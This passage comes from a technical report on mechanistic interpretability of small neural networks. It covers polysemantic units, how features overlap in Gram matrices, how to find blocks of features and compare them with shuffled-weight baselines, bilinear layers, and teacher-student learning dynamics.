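The basic autoencoder has no activation function on its hidden layer, so its individual units have no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there so that they could study individual units. At each level of sparsity, they trained a thousand networks with ten features and five units and kept the best. With dense features, each unit responded to a single feature. As sparsity increased, more units became polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several features, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic units.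 However, the hidden ReLU doesn't help with this task. If the hidden units have biases, training makes all the biases positive, which keeps the units in the range where the ReLU has no effect.

Polysemantic units can result from a shortage of units, but Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can also come to share a unit when there are enough units for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity. It starts when the random initial weights happen to give several features their strongest connection to the same unit. Training then strengthens these connections.

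A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, often used to encourage sparse weights, can keep two features on the same unit even when another unit is empty. A column of length 1 has a penalty of 1 if all its weight is on one unit, but 1.41 if the weight is spread equally over two. The penalty therefore concentrates each column on a single unit, usually one where its weight was already larger. If two features settle on the same unit with opposite signs, they form an antipodal pair, which adds very little to the loss when the data is sparse. Moving one of them to an empty unit would temporarily spread its weight over two units, which increases the penalty. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, noise during training can also preserve the initial arrangement.

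Features often share a unit by chance. If 100 features each choose one of 100 units at random, about 50 pairs of features will choose the same unit on average. With 1,000 units, the average is still about five. Training removes some of these collisions, since two features with the same sign on a unit would leak into each other's outputs. But *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result that a constant fraction of the collisions can persist as polysemantic units, even when units outnumber features. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and also observed the effect in trained ones.

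An entry of −1 in G can result from a shortage of dimensions or from chance, and the total capacity can help to distinguish the two. A layer with at least as many units as features could give every feature a capacity of 1, and each antipodal pair reduces the total by one. For example, if a layer has 100 units and 100 features, and 20 of the features are in such pairs, its total capacity is 90, so ten dimensions go unused while unrelated features share units.

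## How are blocks found and told from chance?

In the examples so far, the blocks were easy to see because the features were already in a convenient order. Here is the Gram matrix for rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails again, with the same five features in a different order:

```
             rock   heads  paper  tails  scissors
  rock        1.0    0     −0.5    0     −0.5
  heads       0      1      0     −1      0
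  paper      −0.5    0      1.0    0     −0.5
  tails       0     −1      0      1      0
  scissors   −0.5    0     −0.5    0      1.0
```

The overlaps and the two blocks are unchanged, but the plot now looks like a checkerboard. Only 24 of the 120 possible orders show both blocks as squares along the diagonal. With a hundred features in ten groups, almost no order shows all the blocks this way. Ivanov and colleagues therefore treat the clean squares as an artefact of how the features are numbered. A plot in the original order can look diffuse even if every feature belongs to a neat block, so we have to find the groups before drawing the plot.

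### From weights to a reordered plot

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Measure the length of each column of W, and drop the features whose columns are close to zero.
2. Divide each remaining column by its length, so that the inner products become cosines.
3. Take the absolute value or the square of each cosine.
4. Cluster the features, using these numbers as the strengths of the links between them.
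5. Reorder the rows and columns so that features in the same cluster are next to each other.
6. Calculate the share of the squared overlap that lies inside the clusters.

The exact cutoff in step 1 rarely matters in toy autoencoders. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports column lengths close to either 0 or 1 in networks with 1,000 features, at several widths and degrees of superposition, so any cutoff near 0.5 would work. Other networks may have columns of every length in between, in which case trying several cutoffs is worthwhile. Skipping the step is worse than using an imperfect cutoff, because the cosines of unused columns are mostly noise.

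Step 3 is needed because a negative overlap links two features as strongly as a positive one. An antipodal pair has a cosine of −1, so a clustering method that treats cosines as similarities would put its two features as far apart as possible. Squaring also gives small overlaps less weight. The squares of ten cosines of 0.1 add up to only 0.1, while the square of a single cosine of 0.9 is 0.81.

The score in step 6 is

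share inside = (sum of cos² over pairs in the same cluster) / (sum of cos² over all pairs)

The pairs exclude the diagonal, since each feature has a cosine of 1 with itself in any network. The score is always 1 if there is only one cluster, so it must be compared with a baseline. If the overlap were spread evenly over all pairs, the share inside clusters would equal the fraction of pairs inside clusters. For ten clusters of ten features, that is 450 of 4,950 pairs, or about 9 per cent.

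### Thresholds and forced cuts

Blocks are easy to find if G contains exact zeros. They are the connected components of a graph that links any two features that overlap. Elhage and colleagues drew such "feature geometry graphs", weighting each link by the absolute inner product. But in most trained networks no entry is exactly zero, so every feature is linked to every other. The usual fix is to ignore overlaps below some threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine which blocks are found.

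The chain network from the opening section has three overlaps, with cosines of 0.71, 0.5 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, all four features are in one block. With a threshold of 0.6, features 1 and 2 form a block and the other two are separate, and with 0.8 every feature is its own block. The blocks also depend on normalising, because all three overlaps equal 1 in G, so no threshold on G would group features 1 and 2 without the others.

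A threshold can also create blocks out of noise. If we draw 100 random directions in 20 dimensions, about 20 of the 4,950 pairs will have an absolute cosine above 0.6. These pairs link roughly a third of the features into a dozen or so small groups, which could be mistaken for antipodal pairs and triangles. At a threshold of 0.5, about 100 pairs qualify, enough to link most of the features into one large group.

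Spectral clustering needs no threshold. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used it in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* to group the units of whole networks, and it can also be applied to a table of squared cosines. The algorithm is designed to find clusters with a low normalised cut. Each cluster contributes a fraction to this cut, which is the strength of the links that leave the cluster divided by the total strength of its features' links. The normalised cut is the sum of these fractions, so dividing it by the number of clusters, k, gives the average fraction of link strength that crosses a cluster's boundary.

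Finding the best grouping exactly is too slow for all but small graphs, so the algorithm approximates it. Let A be the table of link strengths, with zeros on its diagonal, and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The algorithm computes the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹A with the k smallest eigenvalues. These give each feature k coordinates, and the standard method k-means groups features whose coordinates are close. If the graph has exactly k unconnected pieces, all the features in a piece have identical coordinates, so the groups match the pieces exactly.

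The researcher has to choose k, and k-means returns k clusters whether or not the network has any. For the ring of four unit vectors at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, k-means with k = 2 can pair 0° with 45° and 90° with 135°, or 45° with 90° and 135° with 0°. Either way, half of the squared overlap lies inside the clusters, compared with a third if it were spread evenly across all pairs, so both groupings get the same score, which suggests some block structure. When different starting points for k-means give different groups with similar scores, the boundaries between the groups probably mean little.

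### How large are overlaps by chance?

Cosines between random unit vectors provide a baseline. If we choose the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so if its direction is random, each square averages 1/m. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is about 0.22 in 20 dimensions.

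Training can make the overlaps smaller than this, but not by much. If n columns have length 1, the diagonal of G adds up to n, and so do its eigenvalues. With m hidden units, at most m of these eigenvalues are non-zero. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the same number as the squares of its eigenvalues, and this number is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal:

Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ² = Σₑ λₑ² ≥ m(n/m)² = n²/m

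*Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) gives this argument. Any set of vectors that reaches the bound is a "unit norm tight frame" (*Low coherence unit norm tight frames*, 2018). For such a set, WWᵀ is n/m times the identity (*Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, 2009). This is the balance condition from the previous section, applied to the whole hidden space.

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squared cosines must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100, which leaves at least 400 for the 9,900 off-diagonal entries. Their mean square is therefore at least 0.040, and their root mean square at least 0.20. For random vectors, the total is 595 on average and the root mean square is 0.22. Training can therefore reduce the typical overlap by at most about a tenth below the random level, so the size of that overlap is almost no help in determining how the network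 has organised its features.

As with the four vectors in a plane, completely different arrangements can have the same total. For example, the 20 dimensions can be divided into ten perpendicular planes, with ten features in each, spaced evenly around a circle. The squared cosines in each row then add up to 5, so the total over all 100 rows is 500, exactly at the bound. Every entry outside the ten blocks is zero, and inside them the root-mean-square cosine between different features is 0.67.

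A diffuse arrangement with the same total gives each feature a position on all ten circles. The features are numbered from 1 to 100, and each circle has a different speed, a whole number from 1 to 49. On each circle, feature j sits at an angle of j times that circle's speed, in hundredths of a turn. After the feature vectors are rescaled to length 1, the cosine between two of them is the average of ten different cosines, which is usually small but seldom zero. This arrangement is also a tight frame.

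| 100 features in 20 dimensions | Sum of squared cosines | Root-mean-square overlap | Share inside ten groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 595 on average | 0.22 | about 9% for arbitrary groups |
| Every feature on all ten circles | 500 | 0.20 | about 9% for arbitrary groups |
| Ten features in each plane | 500 | 0.20 | 100% if grouped by plane |

Both arrangements at the bound also give every feature a capacity of 1/5. A block pattern therefore shows how a network distributes overlap among pairs of features, but it can't show that the network has less overlap in total.

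### Comparing with shuffled weights

The 9 per cent in the table is for groups chosen without looking at the overlaps. A clustering algorithm chooses groups because their overlaps are large, so it will score above 9 per cent even on random vectors. The fair comparison is to run the whole procedure on many randomised versions of W, with the same k, and count how many score as high as the real network.

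Different ways of randomising W preserve different properties. Replacing every column with a random direction gives the 1/√m baseline, but this assumes that weights are as likely to be negative as positive. If all the weights are positive, even unrelated columns overlap heavily because they point into the same corner of the space. For example, if the weights are the absolute values of draws from a normal distribution, the cosines will be around 0.64. Shuffling the entries within each column accounts for this because it keeps the column's weights, and therefore its length, and changes only which unit gets which weight. This makes sense when the hidden layer has an activation function. Without one, the individual units have no special meaning, so random directions are the better choice.

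Filan and colleagues have done the most thorough comparison of this sort, though not on Gram matrices. They treated a whole network as a graph, with inputs, hidden units and outputs as nodes and absolute weights as links. Two inputs tend to end up in the same cluster if they feed the same units, so the clusters reflect unit sharing more than overlap. The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 units each. For each trained network, they computed the normalised cut with 12 clusters, which is lower when the clusters are clearer. They then shuffled the weights within every layer and recomputed the cut, repeating this 50 times.

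The results below are for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Dropout switches off random units during training, and pruning removes weights, here 90 per cent of them. The L₁ penalty applies to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

| Training | Normalised cut | Average for shuffles | Runs with a lower cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
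| Standard, then pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L₁ penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L₁ penalty, then pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

The L₁ results show why the shuffles matter. Before pruning, networks trained with the penalty had a lower cut than standard networks, and also lower than the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained networks. Their shuffled versions had a much lower cut still, so the low cut is not evidence that the penalty produces modules. A few large weights among many small ones are enough to make a graph easy to divide, even when their positions are random, and the positions in the trained networks made division harder than random positions did.

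The other networks had lower cuts than their shuffles in every run, but this doesn't make them strongly modular or close to block-diagonal. A cut of 10.02 with 12 clusters means that, on average, 84 per cent of a cluster's link strength goes to other clusters. In the pruned networks with dropout, the average was 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for their shuffles.

The number of clusters also affected the result. Filan and colleagues repeated the test on 40 pruned networks, with 320 shuffles for each. With 4, 7 and 10 clusters, 37, 40 and 39 of the networks had a lower cut than all their shuffles, but none did with two clusters. A network that seems to have no structure with one number of clusters may therefore have some with another. Some networks had a cut close to zero only because a few units had become disconnected from the rest, so Filan and colleagues retrained them. A Gram matrix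 has a similar problem if it has a few isolated features and one large diffuse block, since nearly all the overlap will then lie inside the blocks.

Some of the clustering seemed to come from learning. Networks that failed to learn the random images they were trained on were no more clustered than their shuffles. When the task was easy enough for the networks to memorise the random labels, all ten trained without dropout were more clustered than every one of their shuffles.

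To see whether separate inputs produce separate clusters, Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in each image. In one version, the digits were different and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could usefully process the two halves separately before combining them. In the other, both digits belonged to the same class, which was also the label. After pruning, the networks trained on sums had a cut 0.72 lower than that of their shuffled versions, while the gap for networks trained on matching digits was 0.11. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, so the evidence that the task caused the clusters is mixed.

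The zeros in a pruned network can form a pattern, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights, leaving the zeros in place. The resulting networks were easier to divide than networks with all their weights shuffled, so some of the clustering came from which weights pruning had removed. The trained networks were even easier to divide, so the sizes of the remaining weights contributed too. Both shuffles would be informative for the first layer of any network with many exact zeros.

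### Eigenvalues of WWᵀ

Spectral methods can also work on the unit Gram matrix K = WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. Reordering the features replaces W with WP, where P is a permutation matrix, and (WP)(WP)ᵀ = WWᵀ. K also has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G. If Gv = λv with λ ≠ 0, then K(Wv) = W(Gv) = λ(Wv). Wv is not zero, because its squared length is λ times that of v, so W turns an eigenvector of G into an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue. With 100 features and 20 units, the 20 × 20 matrix K therefore has all the non-zero eigenvalues of the 100 × 100 matrix G.

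Ivanov and colleagues use K to describe how each feature spreads over the hidden space. The eigenvectors of K with the same eigenvalue λₑ span an eigenspace, and Pₑ is the projection onto it. The share of feature i in this eigenspace is

pᵢₑ = |Pₑwᵢ|² / |wᵢ|²

Each feature's shares add up to 1 and, together with the eigenvalues, make up what Ivanov and colleagues call its spectral measure. A feature is localised if one eigenspace holds the full share of 1. Rock, for example, is localised at the triangle's eigenvalue of 1.5, and heads is localised at the pair's eigenvalue of 2.

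The spectral measure also determines the feature's capacity, which is its squared length divided by the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the feature's shares. For the first four-unit network from the opening section, the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38, each occurring twice. Feature 1's shares are 72 per cent at 2.62 and 28 per cent at 0.38. The weighted average is 2 and the column has length 1, so the capacity is 1/2, as before.

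If a layer uses all its capacity, every feature is localised, so a feature's capacity should be proportional to its squared length within an eigenspace, with a slope of 1/λ. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on the roughly 3.3 million features in their 3,200 toy autoencoders. They fitted a line for each group of features and compared the fit with how localised the group was. The prediction held best at low sparsity, where fewer features spread over several eigenspaces.

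A total capacity close to m is weak evidence that features are localised, because a feature that spreads over similar eigenvalues loses very little capacity. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if a feature's eigenvalues all lie between a and b, its capacity falls short of the upper bound wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ by a fraction of at most ((b − a)/(b + a))². For a feature that spreads over the eigenvalues 1.5 and 2, this limit is only 2 per cent. Such a feature could overlap with both the triangle and the pair while barely lowering the total capacity.

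A more serious difficulty is that different blocks can have the same eigenvalue, like the two perpendicular antipodal pairs in the previous section. In the four-unit network, features 1 and 3 are in separate blocks but have identical spectral measures. In the arrangement with ten separate planes, K is 5 times the identity, so all 100 features are in a single eigenspace. The diffuse arrangement on ten circles has exactly the same K, and all its features are localised too. No method that uses only K, or only the eigenvalues of G, can distinguish ten clean blocks from no blocks. This problem is likely to be common in toy autoencoders with equally important and equally sparse features, since such networks often contain many antipodal pairs.

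Training noise will separate equal eigenvalues slightly, but this can make the result harder to interpret. For example, suppose two perpendicular antipodal pairs tilt slightly towards each other, so that a feature from one pair has a cosine of 0.02 with a feature from the other. The eigenvalues of K change from 2 and 2 to 2.04 and 1.96, and the new eigenvectors lie halfway between the pairs. Each feature now has about half its share at each eigenvalue, so it looks spread out even though G is almost perfectly block-diagonal. Treating eigenvalues this close as equal removes the false spread, but it puts the two pairs back into one group.

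The entries of G are needed to separate such groups. Ivanov and colleagues use them to identify shapes, because capacity alone cannot distinguish a cube from a square antiprism, since both place eight features in three dimensions with a capacity of 3/8 each. The team computes the Gram matrix of the features in one eigenspace and compares its eigenvectors with those of known symmetric arrangements. To find blocks, it is enough to cluster the squared cosines within each eigenspace, with the same choice of k and the same need for shuffles as before.

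## When does the matrix determine the function?

Blocks that survive a comparison with shuffled weights are a real property of W, but whether we can infer anything about the output from them depends on the rest of the network. In a few architectures, G and the biases are enough to compute every output, so two networks with the same G and biases behave identically.

The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, whose output is ReLU(Gx + b), is one network whose function depends on the first-layer weights only through the Gram matrix G. A network with squared activations is another, even though its hidden layer is nonlinear and its output doesn't reuse the input weights.

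### Squared activations

Let each hidden unit square its weighted sum, and set all the output weights to 1 and all the hidden biases to 0. With a constant b added at the output, the network computes

f(x) = Σₖ (rₖ·x)² + b = xᵀWᵀWx + b = xᵀGx + b

or, written out by feature,

f(x) = Σᵢ Gᵢᵢxᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + b

The coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is therefore 2Gᵢⱼ, because Gᵢⱼ and Gⱼᵢ both contribute. The mixed difference from the opening section, taken with both features at 1, is also 2Gᵢⱼ. In this network, two features interact exactly when they overlap. If G is block-diagonal, f is a sum of separate functions, one for each block.

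Unit sharing is still a different matter. Take two units with rows (1,1) and (1,−1):

(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂²

Each unit takes both features as input and produces an interaction term, 2x₁x₂ in one and −2x₁x₂ in the other, and the two terms cancel. G has 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which correctly shows that the features don't interact. A network with rows (√2,0) and (0,√2) computes the same function with one feature per unit. The terms cancel because the units square their weighted sums, so the same weights with ReLU units would leave an interaction.

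If the hidden units have biases, squaring rₖ·x + bₖ adds terms that are linear in the features. No linear term involves two features, so G still gives every interaction. We need the biases and W for the rest of the function.

The outputs also determine G, since two different symmetric matrices never give the same quadratic function, but they don't determine W. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, study a "student" network that learns from the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with squared activations. Any rotation of the teacher's weight vectors produces the same outputs, so the student's target is the average of the vectors' outer products, which is the teacher's G up to scale. (Their W has one column per unit, so their WWᵀ is what this report calls G.) Each output is linear in that matrix, so the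 learning problem becomes estimating a matrix from linear measurements. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues similarly that we should measure a quadratic network's complexity on its matrix, because many sets of weights give the same matrix.

### The cost of an off-diagonal entry

The single-output network of Scherlis and colleagues is of this kind, and its expected loss is a simple function of G. The target is y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The task has no interactions between features, so every nonzero off-diagonal entry of G is an error. If the network has fewer units than features, it can avoid these errors only by ignoring some features.

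Suppose the features are independent, with mean zero, variance one and the same kurtosis κ, which for such features is the average of xᵢ⁴. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. The network's error is xᵀDx plus a constant, where D is G with the importances subtracted from its diagonal. The best choice of b cancels the average error, so the expected loss is the variance of xᵀDx. Each diagonal term Dᵢᵢxᵢ² has variance (κ − 1)Dᵢᵢ², each pair 2Dᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ has variance 4Dᵢⱼ², and all these terms are uncorrelated. Adding them up gives

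E[L] = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (Gᵢᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ Gᵢⱼ²

Scherlis and colleagues say the second sum measures "hallucinated correlations", because the output varies with xᵢxⱼ when the target doesn't. A higher kurtosis increases the loss from errors on the diagonal but doesn't change the loss from an overlap.

Two features of importance 1 and a single unit are enough to show where the balance tips. With one unit, G₁₂² = G₁₁G₂₂. If s stands for G₁₁ + G₂₂, the loss becomes

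E[L] = (κ − 1)(s² − 2s + 2) + 2(3 − κ)G₁₁G₂₂

For a given s, the product G₁₁G₂₂ is zero if the unit represents only one feature and largest if it represents both equally. Sharing the unit therefore raises the loss when κ is below 3, lowers it when κ is above 3, and makes no difference at exactly 3. Scherlis and colleagues prove more generally that the best network gives each feature a full dimension or none when the kurtosis is 3 or less, and that features share dimensions only when it is above 3.

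The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. For a feature that is active with probability p, and when active has a value distributed uniformly over an interval centred on zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p). This exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6, so sharing lowers the loss in that range. The threshold is close to the 4/7 at which an antipodal pair starts to lower the loss in the toy autoencoder, although the tasks and input distributions differ. At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, and the lowest loss for the two features is 17 without sharing and about 3.6 with it.

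A feature's importance also affects how much of a dimension it gets. With six features and three units, a kurtosis of 18, and an importance of 1 for five of the features, the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues give the sixth a full dimension if its importance is above about 2.1, none if it is below about 0.18, and a fraction of one in between. At a kurtosis of 3, the sixth feature jumps from none to a full dimension as its importance passes 1. They also trained versions with ReLU units and with GELU units (a smoother relative of the ReLU) and found the same overall pattern, with a sharp jump for mildly sparse features and a gradual change for very sparse ones. So the quadratic model is a fair guide to when features share dimensions in those networks, even though xᵀGx no longer describes what they compute.

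### Unequal output weights

A network whose output weights are all 1 can't compute x₁x₂ by itself. The size of Gᵢⱼ is at most √(GᵢᵢGⱼⱼ), so two features can interact only if each also contributes its own square. Negative output weights remove this restriction, but they also break the link between G and the function. With output weights a₁, …, aₘ on the diagonal of a matrix A, we have

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ(rₖ·x)² + b = xᵀWᵀAWx + b

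The interactions are now the off-diagonal entries of WᵀAW, and those of G can be wrong in both directions:

| Rows of W | Output weights | G₁₂ | Function (with b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) and (1,−1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2x₁² + 2x₂² |
| (1,1) and (1,−1) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 4x₁x₂ |
| (4,0) and (0,4) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 16x₁² − 16x₂² |
| (5,3) and (3,5) | 1 and −1 | 30 | 16x₁² − 16x₂² |

Changing one sign turns a function with no interaction into a pure interaction but leaves G the same. The last two networks compute the same function, but the columns are orthogonal in one and have a cosine of 0.88 in the other.

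*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) describes the freedom to change weights without changing the function, which underlies these examples. Doubling a unit's row and dividing its output weight by four changes G but leaves WᵀAW and the function unchanged. When the output weights are 1 and −1, some ways of mixing the rows that are not rotations also preserve WᵀAW, including the step from the third network to the fourth. If all the output weights are positive, we can make the Gram matrix equal WᵀAW by multiplying each row by the square root of its output weight and setting the output weights to 1.

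No such repair exists for higher powers. If the units cube their inputs, rows (1,1) and (1,−1) with output weights of 1 give 2x₁³ + 6x₁x₂², which has an interaction. Rows (√2,0) and (0,√2) have the same G, but with the same output weights they give about 2.83(x₁³ + x₂³), which has no interaction. For cubes and higher powers, Arjevani and colleagues show that if a network isn't too wide, then for almost any choice of weights, no other weights compute the same function, except those obtained by reordering or rescaling the units. With cubes and ten inputs, this holds for up to 21 units. In such networks, rotating W generally changes the function but not G.

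### Bilinear layers

A network with several outputs has a different set of output weights for each, so even with squared units it needs a separate WᵀAW for every output. Bilinear layers use the same idea in a more flexible form. Each unit computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them, so unit k produces (rₖ·x)(sₖ·x). A squared unit is the special case in which the two weight vectors are equal. An output with weights a₁, …, aₘ is then xᵀQx, where

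Q = ½ Σₖ aₖ(rₖᵀsₖ + sₖᵀrₖ)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q an interaction matrix. Its off-diagonal entries give the interactions for that output exactly, with no data needed. Its eigenvectors uₑ and eigenvalues λₑ split the output into

xᵀQx = Σₑ λₑ(uₑ·x)²

Each output therefore behaves like a small network of squared units with perpendicular weight vectors, whatever the real units look like.

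Pearce and colleagues first tried this on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Their networks turned each image into 512 numbers, passed these through a bilinear layer, and produced one output per class. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each class were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the top stroke in slightly different places, and the next two detected the bottom curve. Repeated training runs gave similar top eigenvectors, with cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 between them. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent.

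A picture that resembles a pen stroke is weak evidence on its own, but two further experiments provide stronger evidence. The first used a task whose correct answer was known, in which a network had to decide whether an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The interaction matrix had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, while the others were no bigger than about 0.04, and the eigenvector for the large one was enough to do the task. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset and a hint to work out the same rule, though they were studying a conventional network, where this method doesn't apply. In the second experiment, Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to build patterns that, when added to images, made the network mistake them for a chosen digit. These patterns misled the network more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled. For a network trained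 without noise on its inputs, the eigenvectors showed that it relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image, and a pattern confined to those pixels was enough to mislead it.

The same paper applies the method to small language models with bilinear layers. The inputs and outputs of these layers don't come with features, so the team took them from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature became active after negations such as "not" and made positive words more likely. In the feature's interaction matrix, the entries linking negation features to negative-sentiment features were large, while the diagonal entries for both were near zero. A Gram matrix can't have this pattern, because a zero on its diagonal forces the whole row to be zero. Writing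 a product of two quantities as squares requires one positive and one negative square, as in 4x₁x₂ above, and the matrix did have two outlying eigenvalues of opposite sign, 0.62 and −0.66. Together, their eigenvectors predicted the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. Across three language models, though, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs where the feature was active. The correlation depends heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one layer, training the autoencoder sixteen times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its other quality measures barely changed. The interaction matrix is exact for any choice of directions, but finding directions worth interpreting in a deep model still requires data. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed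 to represent a single concept, particularly when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular even when the concepts are not.

Bilinear models seem to perform only slightly worse. After the same number of passes through the data, a 30-million-parameter bilinear language model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for one using SwiGLU, a common choice in current models. With equal training time, the difference was 0.001. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama, by gradually removing the activation function during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change.

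### Gaussian inputs and the unit Gram matrix

For most activation functions, no matrix of inner products gives the output for a particular input. If the inputs follow a known distribution, however, the unit Gram matrix K = WWᵀ can give the output's statistics. As the opening section mentioned, K holds the covariances of the units' weighted sums when the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Writing hₖ = rₖ·x for the sum into unit k, we have

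E[hₖhₗ] = Σᵢⱼ WₖᵢWₗⱼE[xᵢxⱼ] = Σᵢ WₖᵢWₗᵢ = Kₖₗ

because E[xᵢxⱼ] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. If the features are also Gaussian, the sums are jointly Gaussian, and a mean and a covariance matrix describe a Gaussian distribution completely. K, together with the biases and output weights, then fixes how often the network produces each output, whatever the activation function. It doesn't fix which inputs produce them. If we swap the weights of two features throughout W, K stays the same and the function generally changes.

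To find out whether a network computes the right thing, we need a second matrix that compares it with the target. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, take the target from a teacher network with weight vectors t₁, t₂, and so on. Both networks are soft committee machines, meaning that all their output weights are 1, and the activation function is erf(h/√2), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Let Rₖₗ = rₖ·tₗ be the inner products between student and teacher vectors, and Tₖₗ = tₖ·tₗ those within the teacher. As they set out in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, the weighted sums of both networks together have the covariance matrix

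```
   K    R
   Rᵀ   T
```

The error is half the average squared difference between the two outputs. Expanding the square leaves averages of products of two activations, and each average depends only on the variances of two weighted sums and their covariance. For this activation function the result is

error = (1/π) [ Σₖₗ arcsin(Kₖₗ / √((1 + Kₖₖ)(1 + Kₗₗ))) + Σₖₗ arcsin(Tₖₗ / √((1 + Tₖₖ)(1 + Tₗₗ))) − 2 Σₖₗ arcsin(Rₖₗ / √((1 + Kₖₖ)(1 + Tₗₗ))) ]

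If each network has one unit with a weight vector of length 1, the formula reduces to 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(R/2), where R is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The result is 1/3 when the vectors are perpendicular, about 0.17 when R is 0.5, and 0 when the vectors coincide.

With three units in each network and perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1, a student that copies the teacher has K equal to the identity matrix and an error of 0. A student with three perpendicular unit vectors that are also perpendicular to all the teacher's vectors has the same K, but R is zero and the error is 1. A diagonal K therefore shows that the student's units respond to different directions in the input, but not whether those directions match the teacher's.

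Saad and Solla also derived equations for how K and R change when the student trains on a fresh example at each step. The equations become exact as the number of inputs grows. For three units in each network, the equations track only 15 numbers (six distinct entries of K and nine of R), regardless of the number of inputs. Starting from small random overlaps with the teacher, the student soon reached a plateau on which its three units were almost interchangeable. In the limit of slow learning, every entry of K on this plateau is 0.2, every entry of R is about 0.26 and the error is 0.0203. The student's units all have the same weight vector there, a scaled-down sum of the teacher's three weight vectors.

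The plateau is unstable, and small initial differences eventually end it. Each student unit moves towards one teacher unit and away from the others, until R has a single 1 in each row and column and K is the identity. Units in this state are "specialised". R changes first, and the off-diagonal entries of K begin to fall only later, so a researcher who watches K alone will notice specialisation late.

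How suddenly the network specialises as the amount of training data grows depends on the activation function. For the S-shaped erf, *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* describes an abrupt jump to the specialised state. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds a continuous transition for ReLU units. Afanah and Rosenow also calculate a continuous transition, beyond which the error is the same for 10 hidden units as for a million.

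These results depend on the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. If the inputs are independent and each unit spreads its weights over many of them, the weighted sums will be close to Gaussian even if the inputs are not, but in a toy network with a handful of sparse features they need not be. The assumption can also affect how hard training looks. Arjevani and colleagues prove that networks with squared activations generally have exponentially more critical points (settings of the weights where the loss is locally flat) when the input distribution is not Gaussian.

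"Specialised" here means that each student unit matches a teacher unit, which may itself combine several features. If the teacher's rows are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), a perfectly specialised student has the same rows in some order. K and G are then both the identity matrix, even though each unit gives weight to both features.

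## How can the matrix and the function disagree?

If every unit squares its weighted sum and has an output weight of 1, two features interact exactly when they overlap. With ReLU units, neither overlap nor interaction implies the other, and only two weaker rules hold.

As the opening section showed, in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, two features that overlap must share a hidden unit, and so must two features that interact. Features that share a unit need not overlap or interact, so these rules don't let us infer interaction from overlap or overlap from interaction.

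### Orthogonal columns can interact

Consider two features and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

```
      W           G = WᵀW

   1    1          2   0
   1   −1          0   2
```

The columns are orthogonal, so G is diagonal. The mixed difference at (1, 2) is f(1, 2) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 2) + f(0, 0) = 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1, so the features interact.

Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, we can also write the function as

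f(x) = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|)

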